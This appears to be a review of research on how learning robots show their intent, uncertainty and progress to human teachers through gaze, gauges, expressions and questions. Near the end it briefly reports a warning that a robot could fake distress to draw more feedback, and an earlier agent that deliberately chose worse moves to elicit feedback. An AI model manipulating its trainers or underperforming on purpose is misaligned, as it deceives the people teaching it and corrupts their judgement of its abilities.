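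The videos show how the signals helped. People kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and dropped their hand when it looked back at them. If someone wanted to name the blue button but saw the robot looking at the red one, they quickly named the red one instead. People without these cues often named the buttons faster than the robot could follow. They found out a lesson had failed only when they asked for a button by name, and by then it was harder to work out what had gone wrong.

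The signals may make sessions slightly longer when there are few errors. For sessions with at most one error, the thesis reports 90 seconds with signals and 82 without, but the earlier paper by Breazeal and colleagues reports 64 with and 82 without, so the two sources disagree on whether signals slow these sessions down or speed them up. They agree closely on the overall times, which the earlier paper reports as 101 seconds with signals and 175 without.

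The experiment tested Leonardo's signals together, including blinks and small shifts of posture that only made it look alive, so we can't tell from it which signals mattered. It also involved a very simple kind of learning, attaching a name to an object. In that kind of learning, the robot's gaze shows almost everything it is about to store, which would not be true for a Q-learner.

### Predicting the teacher's next move

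Sophie and Leonardo act during their lessons, so the teacher can watch what they do. A robot that learns from demonstrations may just stand there while the person does the task. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes that such a robot predict the teacher's next action and show the prediction before the teacher acts. In the paper's example, a person sorts objects into bins, and when the person picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go.

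The robot learns by inverse reinforcement learning, which means that it watches someone's actions and infers which rewards would explain them. It considers many possible reward rules. One rule might give a high reward for putting an object in the nearest bin, another for putting it in a bin of the same shape. The robot's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each rule. Four calculations turn this belief into a glance:

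P(action, given a rule) ∝ exp(β × Q-value of the action under that rule)

new belief in a rule ∝ P(teacher's action, given that rule) × old belief in the rule

P(action) = sum over all rules of [belief in the rule × P(action, given that rule)]

speed of the glance = maximum speed × P(most probable action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the robot rescales the values to add up to 1. The number β sets how strictly the robot expects people to follow a rule, from making many slips when β is low to choosing the best action almost every time when it is high. The last line applies when an action's result is certain, as it is when putting an object in a bin. Otherwise, the robot also multiplies by the probability of the result it predicts.

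Suppose there are three bins, A, B and C. The teacher picks up an object that lies nearest to A but has the shape and colour of B. The robot's belief is 0.6 for "nearest bin", 0.3 for "same shape" and 0.1 for "same colour". The first rule gives bin A a probability of 0.9, and the other two give bin B a probability of 0.9. Under each rule, every remaining bin gets 0.05. The predictions are then:

P(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.56

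P(B) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.39

P(C) = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05

The robot therefore looks at A, turning its head at 56 per cent of full speed. A teacher who sorts by shape can see that the robot's guess is wrong and puts the object in B. The second formula then changes the belief to about 0.08 for "nearest bin", 0.69 for "same shape" and 0.23 for "same colour". If the teacher picks up a similar object, the robot will look at B, at 83 per cent of full speed.

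The faster glance could mislead the teacher. The robot still hasn't learned whether shape or colour matters, but both rules point to B, so it is confident about the bin. The speed shows how sure the robot is of its next action, and it can be much less sure of the rule. To expose the remaining doubt, the teacher needs an object whose shape matches one bin, whose colour matches another and which lies nearest to the third. The robot would then look at the bin that matches the object's shape at only 64 per cent of full speed. Teachers who understand the signal can choose such test cases themselves, or a designer could have the system suggest them.

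### What teachers gained from the predictions

Huang and colleagues first simulated ideal teachers to find out when the predictions should help. A teacher who already understands the learner perfectly gains nothing from them. If the learner starts with an unexpected preference for one rule, the predictions help the teacher choose better examples. If the learner lacks a feature that the task requires, no example can teach it the task, but the simulated teachers still benefited because without predictions they greatly overestimated what the learner could do.

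The researchers then asked 87 people online to teach an animated character to sort objects arranged in two rings. Objects from the inner ring went in the nearest bin, and objects from the outer ring went in the bin with the same shape. When predictions were on, the character moved towards the bin it expected and stated its guess in words, so participants didn't have to interpret a glance. Each participant taught one of three kinds of learner. The researchers compared final performance and mental model discrepancy, which is the teacher's estimate of the learner's ability minus its measured ability.

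| Learner | Effect of predictions on its final performance | Effect on the teacher's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference among rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Started with a strong preference for the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Could not take shape into account | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

The third learner could not learn the rule for the outer ring, but teachers had no way of knowing this in advance. When they saw its wrong predictions, they showed it more objects from the outer ring and kept teaching for longer, until they realised that it would never learn. The extra teaching didn't improve the learner, but the teachers ended up understanding its limits more accurately. They were also less happy to teach it again. Someone deciding whether to rely on a robot needs to know its limits, even though discovering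 them would lower the display's score in a satisfaction survey.

Every participant taught first without predictions and then with them, so practice may account for some of the gains. Huang and colleagues chose this order because seeing the predictions first would have shown people how the learner worked, and they could have used that knowledge in the round without predictions. The researchers tried to limit the effect of practice with a trial task and a quiz on the sorting rules. Practice alone also would not easily explain why the effects differed so much among the three learners.

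### When nobody explains the gaze

For their second study, the researchers ran the task in a laboratory with a PR2, a research robot with arms and a movable head. Seventeen students taught it in person, first without feedback and then with gaze. The robot started with the strong preference for the nearest bin, because predictions had improved teaching in that condition online. It didn't speak its guesses, and the researchers didn't tell the students what its gaze meant, because they wanted to see whether people would understand it naturally.

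Only nine of the 17 realised that the gaze reflected the robot's idea of the sorting rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or signalling that it had understood. A turn of the head towards the bin directly in front of the robot looked very much like a nod.

The nine who understood the signal became better at judging how well the robot had learned the rule for the inner ring. They gave more examples from the outer ring, where the robot needed them, and the robot performed better as a result. The other eight showed none of these improvements. This suggests that understanding the signal matters, but the researchers formed the groups after seeing who had understood it, so the nine may have been more attentive teachers in general. The groups were also small, and Huang and colleagues treat the results only as trends.

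The two studies differ most in how openly the learner showed its prediction. A designer can remove much of that difference by telling people, "The robot looks at the bin where it thinks the object belongs." The explanation takes a few seconds, and showing one correct and one incorrect guess would keep people from thinking the robot is nodding. Bystanders, who receive no instructions, will need a plainer signal, such as a light on the bin.

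### Making doubt noticeable

Speed proved a poor way to show confidence. Hardly any of the students who taught the PR2 noticed that its head moved at different speeds. In the online study, varying the character's speed did not significantly affect how well people taught. Those who saw a constant speed found it easier to know when to stop teaching, perhaps because they had less to interpret. But they also tended to overestimate how well the character had learned the shape rule, possibly because a constant speed made it look equally sure of every guess.

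Observers can't tell that a robot is moving at 56 per cent of full speed unless they know what full speed looks like. A distinct change in behaviour avoids this problem. Leonardo, for example, can calculate how probable its current version of a newly taught task is relative to the alternatives. Thomaz had it glance repeatedly between the teacher and the object it was about to use whenever this probability fell below 0.5. This signal is less detailed, since 0.1 and 0.4 produce the same behaviour, but people are more likely to notice a robot looking up at them than a slightly slower turn of the head.

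A robot without a face can show hesitation through the way its arm moves. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) designed four ways for a robot arm to approach an object. The confident version went straight to the object with one pause. The hesitant version accelerated half as hard, stopped five times and slowly drew back 5 centimetres three times. The curious version looked at the object from different angles, and the fearful version shivered and pulled back abruptly. People watched animations of the movements, and for each one they chose the intended description more often than any other and significantly more often than chance.

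That makes pauses and retreats good candidates for showing a learner's doubt, and the learner could use more of them as its confidence falls. However, the participants knew they were judging expressive behaviour and picked from a list of descriptions, whereas a busy teacher may think the arm is faulty. The designers also set the movements by hand, with advice from movement experts, so the study did not test whether people can follow a learner whose real uncertainty changes between attempts.

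The same sensitivity to movement can produce false impressions. In *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers’ perceptions*, 167 people watched a robot practise a task and imagined they had taught it. Its gaze, arm speed and pauses systematically changed how confident and eager to learn it seemed. People will therefore read confidence into a robot's movements whether or not the designer intended it. A robot that always moves briskly will look sure of itself even on its first day of training. To avoid this, the designer has to calculate the timing of its movements from the learner's current estimates rather than leave it to the motors' default settings.

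Gaze is of little use to a teacher who is holding the robot's arm and watching the task. *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022) describes a display on the arm that conveys the robot's uncertainty through touch. Its test, with ten participants, is worth copying for any signal of uncertainty. Participants guided the robot through a task once and tried to identify the part where it was uncertain. They then taught only that part again, and the researchers measured how much the robot's uncertainty fell.

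### When to use these signals, and how failure shows

Signals of intent suit an agent whose teacher is present and can respond within seconds. They work best when the agent has a few options in different places, such as bins or buttons, because a glance can then clearly indicate one of them. An agent needs a recognisable front to glance at something, so a round cleaning robot would need an arrow or a light to show its next direction.

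These signals are a poor choice for long stretches of trial and error. If the untrained cleaning robot paused for one second per direction before each move, its first 2,400 moves could include 2 hours and 40 minutes of pauses. The designer could limit the pauses to moments when someone is watching and a wrong move would do damage, for example next to a vase. Even then, the owner would learn only about the robot's next step, not its gradual improvement over hundreds of runs.

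A failed signal can be hard to detect because people may like it anyway. The eight students who misunderstood the PR2's gaze still said it helped them tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Their confidence rose although their judgement had not improved. A designer should therefore ask people to name the agent's next action and compare their answers with the agent's own prediction. Checking the record of the lesson also helps, because teachers who step in just as often when the agent is sure as when it is unsure are probably not reading the signal.

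People can respond correctly to a signal without understanding it. *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz and Cakmak, describes Junior, a small robot that pokes and grasps objects to learn what they do. When an object lay where Junior couldn't centre it in its view, the robot looked up at the person and then down again. Seven people taught Junior with this behaviour and seven without, and nobody received an explanation of it. Everyone who saw the look responded by moving the object, though none could say precisely what the problem had been. Without the look, people kept waiting for the robot to act, and two had to ask the experimenter for help. Recovery took an average of 11.7 seconds with the look and 13.6 without, but the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded one unusual participant. A correct response may be enough for a practical problem like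 this one, but a teacher who has to choose the next lesson needs to know what the robot has misunderstood.

The most damaging failure is a mistimed signal. In one session, the robot Leonardo happened to nod after the teacher named a button. It had not learned the name, but the teacher took the nod as confirmation and needed longer than usual to find the error. Designers can prevent this by reserving any gesture that looks like agreement for when the learner has stored something, and by keeping it out of the idle movements that make a robot seem alive.

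## Displaying learning progress with gauges and expressions of emotion

A progress display shows how an agent improves over many runs by turning a number from the learning process into something people can read without instruction, such as a bar, a light or a smile. The choice of number matters as much as the choice of picture, because people act on what they see. A teacher may try to shrink a bar marked "uncertainty" or cheer up a robot with a sad face.

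### Two bar graphs above a game of Tetris

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people trained an agent to play Tetris, a computer game in which the player stacks falling pieces to complete and clear rows. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) analyses the same experiment in more depth. The agent used TAMER, a method in which an agent learns to predict its trainer's feedback. Trainers press one key for praise and another for criticism. The agent makes the move for which it predicts the most praise, and it learns nothing from moves that get no feedback.

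One group of trainers saw only the game. A second group also saw a performance graph, with one bar per game for the number of rows cleared. A third saw an uncertainty graph, with one bar per piece and an axis labelled only "high" and "low". The agent counted as uncertain when the trainer had given no feedback in similar positions:

uncertainty = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current position to the three most similar positions in which the trainer gave feedback. The distances depend on 46 features of the board, such as the height of each column and the number of holes.

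Seventy people signed up, and the analysis covers the 51 who trained a single agent. They could train it as often as they liked for seven days. Some had a background in AI and at least eight could not program, so the results apply only partly to laypeople.

| | No graph (16 people) | Performance graph (16) | Uncertainty graph (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | baseline | 220% more | 128% more |
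| Key presses for feedback | baseline | 165% more | 390% more |
| Rows cleared per game by the finished agent | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

The people who gave the most feedback trained the weakest agents on average. The differences in rows cleared, compared with the group without a graph, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27 and 0.24). The evidence for effects on effort is stronger, but Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, as Thomaz did in her study of gaze. With two-tailed tests, the extra time would remain significant only for the performance graph, and the extra feedback only for the uncertainty graph. The uncertainty group still gave much more feedback, with no visible improvement in its agents.

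### Why the trainers worked on the bar

Li and colleagues explain the result with a maxim from management, "you get what you measure". The uncertainty bar shrinks whenever the trainer presses a key, whether or not the feedback is right. Suppose the three most similar positions lie at distances of 10, 20 and 40:

0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 = 17.5

If the trainer presses a key, the current position becomes the nearest one with feedback, at distance 0, and the other distances move down a place:

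0.55 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 6

The bar loses about two thirds of its height, and it would have done so even if the trainer had praised a terrible move. Feedback alone can't raise the bars in the performance graph, because they rise only when the agent clears rows.

The researchers used a simulation to check whether careless feedback could account for the weak agents. They took the records of trainers who had seen no graph, added random praise or criticism to a quarter of the moves that had received no feedback, and retrained the agents. These agents closely matched the real uncertainty group in both final performance and average uncertainty. After about the first 400 pieces, when the agents had largely stopped improving, adding feedback to half of the moves matched the uncertainty bars better. Trainers may have cared even less about the quality of their feedback by then. The simulation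 shows that random key presses could produce the result, but it doesn't establish that trainers pressed keys at random.

Sympathy may also have affected how people trained the agent. Among those who saw the uncertainty graph, people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (correlation −0.73). Perhaps they wanted to reduce the agent's uncertainty. However, the researchers tested 24 correlations, so this one may be a coincidence.

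A better gauge of uncertainty would shrink only when the trainer's feedback helps. TAMER already predicts this feedback, so the display could show how well its predictions match the feedback the trainer then gives. Random key presses would make the match worse, although a trainer who praised everything would still get a good score. The choice of measure also affects how much people teach. When the first feedback was positive, 54 per cent of the teachers who saw Richter and colleagues' mismatch score increased their teaching, compared with 47 per cent of those who saw the robot's performance.

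### Emotions calculated from the TD error

Performance bars are hard to cheat, but they lag behind learning. The cleaning robot's bars, for example, would have stayed low while it was learning fastest. The bars also don't show how a robot learns from its mistakes. One participant in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) said that understanding this would increase their trust in the robot.

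The TD error is a better basis for showing this, because it differs from zero whenever an experience changes one of the agent's estimates. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose that robots express it as emotion, since people already use expressions to judge how a child's learning is going. They define four emotions:

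| Emotion | What happens in the algorithm | Example for a cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | The TD error is positive, so things went better than estimated | It reaches the exit for the first time |
| Distress | The TD error is negative, so things went worse than estimated | It breaks a vase for the first time |
| Hope | The agent simulates a possible future and finds a positive TD error there | It predicts that a new route leads to dirt |
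| Fear | The agent simulates a possible future and finds a negative TD error there | It predicts that its next move could break a vase |

The emotion names are labels for calculations, and Broekens and Chetouani warn against taking them literally. Hope and fear require an agent that can predict the results of its actions, which the cleaning robot cannot do with only a table of Q-values. Joy and distress fade as the agent's estimates become accurate, much as a joke loses its effect when repeated. This could mislead an owner, because a robot that has mastered its task will show no expression when it reaches the exit, while one that is still learning will smile.

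Broekens and Chetouani illustrate their idea with a new household robot that wanders around its owner's bedroom. The owner thinks it is lost and leads it back to the living room. If the robot looked happy, the owner would realise that it was exploring and leave it alone. The robot would look happy because it receives an internal reward for reducing its uncertainty about the room, so exploration produces positive TD errors. The simulated cleaning robot has no such reward. Until it finds something, its TD errors are zero and its face would stay blank, at the time when observers are most likely to think that it isn't learning.

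A designer must decide how strong an expression should be and how long it should last, because each TD error covers a single step but a natural smile takes time to appear and fade. Broekens and Chetouani suggest that frustration might suit a long series of negative errors better than distress. They also point out that people who see a robot look afraid will probably expect it to avoid the danger, but the algorithm may not make it do so.

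### What people made of expressive robots

In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (Matarese and Sciutti, 2020), 23 people taught iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, to point to balls in a particular order. They used a joystick to give feedback from −100 to 100. Each person taught the robot in two sessions. In the mechanical session, the robot only pointed. In the expressive session, it looked at a ball before pointing to it, moved its hand in mid-air when uncertain, and changed its facial expression according to whether the TD error was positive, negative or neutral.

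In the mechanical session, participants began giving feedback on average about halfway through the pointing movement. In the expressive session, they began during the look, before the robot pointed. They also rated the expressive robot significantly higher for its ability to feel pleasure (p = 0.002) and joy (p = 0.0001), and for how human (p = 0.0001), alive (p < 0.0001) and likeable (p = 0.037) it seemed.

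These results don't establish Matarese and Sciutti's conclusion that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. The earlier feedback suggests that people could tell which ball the robot was about to choose, but they could tell that from its gaze alone. The ratings show how people perceived the robot, not whether they knew what it had learned. In a fuller account, *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and Rea report that teachers did understand the learning process better with the expressive robot. Movement and gaze revealed its internal state more effectively than its face did. In *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues report that people interpreted the facial expressions as reactions to their own feedback.

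A worse side effect of the hesitant movements was that people gave the robot negative feedback while its hand hovered, even when it went on to choose the right ball. They may have been trying to help, but the robot learned from this feedback, so showing doubt could lower the value it assigned to a correct choice. A designer can avoid this by counting only feedback given after the robot has made its choice clear.

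Other experiments found smaller effects or none. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens (2023) had 61 people teach NAO, a small humanoid robot, the names of three colours. The robot changed the colour of its eyes on request and asked whether it had chosen correctly. For one group, the robot showed no emotions. For another, it expressed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and remarks whenever the absolute TD error, real or simulated, exceeded 0.2. For the third, it also explained its hope or fear, for example by saying "I am hoping for red!"

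The groups did not differ in how quickly the robot learned or in which colours people chose to teach next. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference was that people found the emotional robot more novel than the plain one. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that such expressions neither help nor hurt in simple tasks, though groups of about 20 are too small to rule out moderate effects. They also attribute the lack of effect to the task, because teachers could easily keep track of three colours without help and had to teach all three regardless of the emotions the robot expressed. A fairer test would need a task too complex to follow at a glance, a robot that acts on its own, and emotions that teachers can act on. For example, if a robot looks afraid beside a vase, its teacher has a reason to stop it.

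Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a robot that had to guess a code of two coloured balls while people rated each attempt from −3 to 3. For half of the 28 participants, the robot expressed joy or sadness in response to the ratings. For the others, it also expressed hope or fear about each choice, depending on how settled its estimates were. More people in the second group believed that the robot was learning from them, but the difference was not significant. They also gave higher ratings, averaging 0.93 compared with 0.09, though this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). If the effect is real, the display changed the ratings that the robot was learning from.

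Speech may be easier to interpret than a face. In *Unveiling the Learning Curve*, by Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues, 108 people watched a robot head learn to move two cubes between three pillars. The robot reacted to its TD errors with remarks, facial expressions or both. For example, it said "I am doing great" when the error was between 0.1 and 1. Participants pressed a button when they thought the robot had learned the best solution. The researchers report that remarks made the robot more transparent and that combining them with facial expressions made it seem warmer. But the button presses record only when people became confident, so a designer would also need to check whether the robot had mastered the task by then. Because every group saw some kind of display, the study can't show how much the remarks helped compared with no display.

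For TD errors from zero up to a billionth, the robot says "Not bad" or "I am learning in baby steps". An error of exactly zero means that nothing has changed, so a robot that has finished learning could keep reporting small advances. A designer should give zero its own message or have the robot stay silent.

### The Insight signal

Joy and distress show whether an experience was better or worse than the agent had estimated. Hilpert and colleagues designed Insight to show only that the agent has just learned something. They set five criteria for such a signal:

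| Criterion | What it requires | How Insight aims to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The signal addresses a misunderstanding found in real observers | It targets the belief that an exploring or failing agent isn't learning |
| Interpretability | It corresponds to an idea that people grasp intuitively | It represents an "Aha!" moment |
| Faithfulness | It reflects a process that actually drives the learning | It uses the TD error |
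| Scalability | It works over short and long periods | It averages over an adjustable number of steps |
| Generalizability | It uses standard parts of reinforcement learning | Many algorithms already calculate a TD error |

The calculation takes one line:

Insight = (|TD error 1 step ago| + … + |TD error N steps ago|) / N

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so an unpleasant surprise raises the signal as much as a pleasant one. Averaging makes the signal last longer than a single step, so people have time to notice it. Hilpert and colleagues set N to 5 for the cleaning robot and trained it five times from scratch, for 300 runs each.

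They describe the robot as a standard Q-learner, which calculates its TD error from the best next action, but their formula uses the action the robot actually takes next. The two calculations differ only when the robot's next action is not the best one. The examples below use the best next action.

### Following the signal back from the exit

When the robot first steps onto the exit after four uneventful moves, its last five TD errors are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.0. Insight is therefore 1.0 / 5 = 0.2. The display should show this before the robot goes back to the start, or the owner may think it learned something at the start.

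On the second visit by the same route, the move before the exit also produces an error. It earns no reward, but it leads to a square from which the best move is now worth 0.1, so its TD error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.095. If the robot repeats this route and meets no dirt or vases on it, the errors develop as follows:

| Visit to the exit | Error at third-to-last move | Error at second-to-last move | Error at last move | Insight at the exit |
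|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.900 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.171 | 0.810 | 0.198 |
| 11 | 0.175 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.190 |
| 21 | 0.257 | 0.257 | 0.122 | 0.174 |

By the eleventh visit, the largest error has shifted from the last move to the one before it, and by the twenty-first it has just reached the third-to-last. It shifts back one move roughly every ten visits because the learning rate is 0.1, and on a fourteen-move route it would reach the first move at about the 137th visit. Insight at the exit hardly changes over the first 21 visits, so an owner would mainly notice the signal starting earlier and earlier in each run.

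The simulation showed the same pattern. Once the robot had settled on a successful route, the peak of the signal moved from the exit towards the start, and the signal also appeared on floor squares that gave no reward. By the last third of training, it had faded across most of the room. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that teachers could use this to decide when to stop. Once the signal has faded, further teaching would achieve little if the robot behaves well, but a robot that still behaves badly needs help.

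### Where the signal misleads

Hilpert and colleagues have tested Insight only in simulation, so nobody knows whether laypeople would recognise it as learning. They define the number but don't specify whether a robot should express it through a face, a sound or a light. They also note that more complex tasks will need a longer window. With a window of 50 steps instead of 5, the first visit to the exit would produce an Insight of only 0.02, so the designer would also have to rescale the display.

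The vases pose another difficulty because they produced by far the highest average signal, and it never faded. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma, while stressing that the word is a metaphor. They also give a simpler reason, which is that the robot avoids vases and so seldom gets to correct its estimates of them. After one collision, it will repeat that move only by exploring. With one random pick in ten and four directions, this happens about once in every 40 times it stands on that square. Bringing the next TD error below 0.1 would take 22 collisions, or roughly 880 visits to the square, even if nothing else of value followed the collision. A vase in the open also has four sides, and the robot keeps separate estimates for each of the four combinations of cleaned patches, so it may have to learn about the same vase sixteen times.

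A high signal at a vase thus means the robot's estimate is still far from accurate, although it may already be good enough to keep the robot away. An owner could easily conclude that the robot is obsessed with vases, which is close to one of the misreadings the signal is meant to correct. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that past peaks could explain why a robot avoids an empty corner where a vase once stood. That would require a saved map of the peaks, since the robot produces no signal in a corner it avoids.

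Random rewards would cause a more basic failure. Suppose the exit gives 2 points half the time and nothing the rest of the time. After long training, the robot correctly values the exit at about 1, so every visit produces a TD error of about +1 or −1. Insight at the exit would be at least 0.2 each time, as high as when the robot first discovered it, although nothing remained to learn. A faulty dirt sensor could have the same effect. The simulation could not reveal this problem because its rewards were fixed. One remedy would be to average the signed errors for each move over many visits, so that random ups and downs cancel out while a steady correction remains visible.

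The absolute value also hides whether an outcome was better or worse than the robot had estimated. After four uneventful moves, discovering the exit and breaking a vase both give 0.2. This suits the aim of showing that the robot learns from failures, but a teacher deciding whether to step in needs to know which of the two happened. A light could use brightness for the amount of learning and colour for whether the outcome was better or worse than estimated.

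### Trusting a robot because it looks pleased

Emotional displays may lead people to believe that the robot has feelings, or that it is more capable than it is. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which bar graphs largely avoid, but argue that Insight is faithful because the robot calculates it from real updates to its estimates.

The reply addresses the charge of fakery but not over-trust, because people can misunderstand an accurate signal. The robot that Matarese and Sciutti's participants taught also based its facial expressions on the TD error, and people still rated it as more able to feel pleasure and joy. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens stress that robots don't feel anything as living things do, but a smile can give people the opposite impression. It can also make the robot seem more competent than it is. When the cleaning robot first smiles at the exit, it has corrected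 only one entry in its table and may not have learned anything about the vases yet.

Faithfulness still matters because it rules out some forms of manipulation. Hilpert and colleagues warn that a robot could imitate distress to get more feedback from its teacher. Li and colleagues describe an earlier agent that came close to this by choosing moves it rated as inferior whenever its trainer's feedback became sparse. It received feedback more often than ordinary agents did but performed worse.

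A sensible starting point is a plain light labeled "learning now" next to a separate gauge of how well the robot does its task. The light shows that the robot's estimates are changing, and the gauge keeps the owner from mistaking that change for skill. A designer who wants to add a face should compare it with the light by asking people what the robot has learned, what it can do safely and whether it feels anything. If the face makes people more confident without making their answers more accurate, the designer should remove it.

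## Letting the agent ask questions that reveal what it knows

When an agent asks its teacher a question, the teacher also learns something about the agent. If a cleaning robot asks "May I drive over the rug?", its owner learns that the robot has noticed the rug and has no rule about it yet. In active learning, the agent chooses which questions to ask, usually the ones whose answers would teach it most. These tend to be about whatever the agent is least sure of, so they also show the teacher the gaps in its knowledge. A gauge can show that the agent is unsure, but a question also shows the teacher how to help.

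### Learning the meaning of "red"

Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, explain the method with a simple case. A robot learns about 24 paper shapes, which come in four colours, three forms and two sizes. The teacher has the concept "red" in mind and says whether each shape is an example of it. The robot considers every combination of properties that might define the concept, such as "small and red", and keeps the hypotheses that fit the most labels. Four labels are enough:

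| Shape | Teacher's label | Hypotheses that remain | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Yes | Small red circle; small and red; red circle; small circle; red; small; circle | 7 |
| Small green circle | No | Small red circle; small and red; red circle; red | 4 |
| Large red circle | Yes | Red circle; red | 2 |
| Small red square | Yes | Red | 1 |

A teacher might not think of such useful examples, but the robot can find them through a method called query by committee. The remaining hypotheses act as the committee. For each shape, every hypothesis votes +1 if the shape fits it and −1 if not, and the robot asks about a shape whose average vote is closest to zero. After the first label, the votes on three of the shapes are:

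| Possible question | Hypotheses in favour | Hypotheses against | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small green circle | 3 | 4 | −0.14 |
| Large green circle | 1 | 6 | −0.71 |
| Large blue square | 0 | 7 | −1 |

The robot would learn nothing by asking about the large blue square, because all seven hypotheses already agree on the answer. The small green circle splits them almost evenly, so either answer removes at least three. Six shapes tie for best at this point. By the same count, three tie after the second label and four after the third. The paper gives 12 and 16, which can't be right for this example because only six shapes are red and the hypotheses agree on all the others.

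An attentive teacher can learn a lot from these questions. Asking about the small green circle shows that the robot doesn't yet know whether colour matters. After the teacher answers "no", the robot asks only about red shapes, which suggests that it has worked out the role of colour and is now trying to work out the roles of size and form.

### A pilot with nine teachers

Chao and colleagues tested the method with Simon, a humanoid robot, on a harder task. Simon had to learn four arrangements of two shapes, such as a "snowman" made of a small circle above a large one. It could not speak, so it asked questions with gestures. It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked towards the pile of shapes with the right form and size, and lit up its ears in the right colour. It also shrugged when it was unsure during a test. Seven people taught this version, and two taught a version that never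 asked or shrugged. The researchers didn't explain the gestures to anyone.

Five of the seven teachers who saw the gestures misread them. They thought, for example, that Simon was pointing at a relevant shape or that its ears flashed red because it was angry. They understood that Simon needed more examples, but not which ones.

| Group | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
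| Saw the questions and understood them | 2 | 93.75% | 20.3 min |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 79.52% | 24.6 min |
| Saw the questions but misread them | 5 | 70.76% | 31.9 min |

These figures come from the paper's table and imply an average of about 73 per cent for the last two groups combined, but the paper's text gives 70.76 per cent. The size of the gap between those two groups is therefore uncertain, although Chao and colleagues say that the people who misread the gestures did worse. None of the differences was statistically significant. As with the PR2's gaze, the people who understood the signals may just have been better teachers.

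Misread questions might do harm by leading people to give more examples that teach Simon nothing new. Such examples made up 29.67 per cent of the total in the group that misread the questions, compared with 15.63 per cent in the group that saw no questions. Chao and colleagues suggest that people who saw no questions worked through the shapes systematically, while those who saw the gestures left it to Simon to keep track. They postponed the full experiment until the robot could ask its questions more clearly.

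### Asking aloud

In the follow-up, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, gave Simon a voice. It could now say, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Twenty-four people each taught it four concepts, with a different rule for questions each time:

- Simon never asked.
- Simon asked after every label.
- Simon asked only when the last label had taught it nothing, or when it could already classify more than 80 per cent of the possible arrangements.
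- Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

When Simon never asked questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly. They did significantly better when it asked, whichever of the three rules it followed. They were also better at judging Simon's accuracy, which they overestimated when it asked nothing. Overestimating it could lead a teacher to stop too soon. When Simon did ask, people underestimated its accuracy and kept teaching after it had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant time.

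Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone taught the version without questions first. Each rule also always went with the same concept, and some concepts may have been easier than others.

The kind of question matters too. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, had 18 people teach Simon to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. The robot asked scripted questions of a different kind for each task:

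| Kind of question | Example | Average time to answer | Participants' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3.3 s | 10 of 18 found it easiest |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 24.1 s | 11 of 18 found it least smart |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 7.2 s | 13 of 18 found it smartest |

Feature questions are the most promising for an observer because they name the property in doubt. They also come naturally to people, making up 82 per cent of the questions that 12 people asked when learning tasks from short videos. Many people used the objects to show what they meant, for example by trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same with properties that are hard to put into words. But feature questions were the hardest to understand, and a few participants needed to hear them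 again. The study measured how smart and easy the questions seemed, so it doesn't show whether people could tell afterwards what the robot had learned.

### Questions that are easy to answer

A question can be ideal for the algorithm but too hard for a person to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. To rule out half of the speeds between 0 and 10 metres per second with one question, the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a difference nobody can see. The paper proves that under this popular way of choosing questions, showing the same movement twice counts as a perfect question.

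Their alternative is to choose the question with the highest information gain:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

Suppose the robot estimates that the person is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movements. Its uncertainty about the answer is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If it offers speeds of 4.9 and 5.1, the person can only guess, so their uncertainty is also 1 bit and the gain is 0. If it offers 2 and 8, and the person picks their preferred speed 95 per cent of the time, their uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits and the gain is 0.71.

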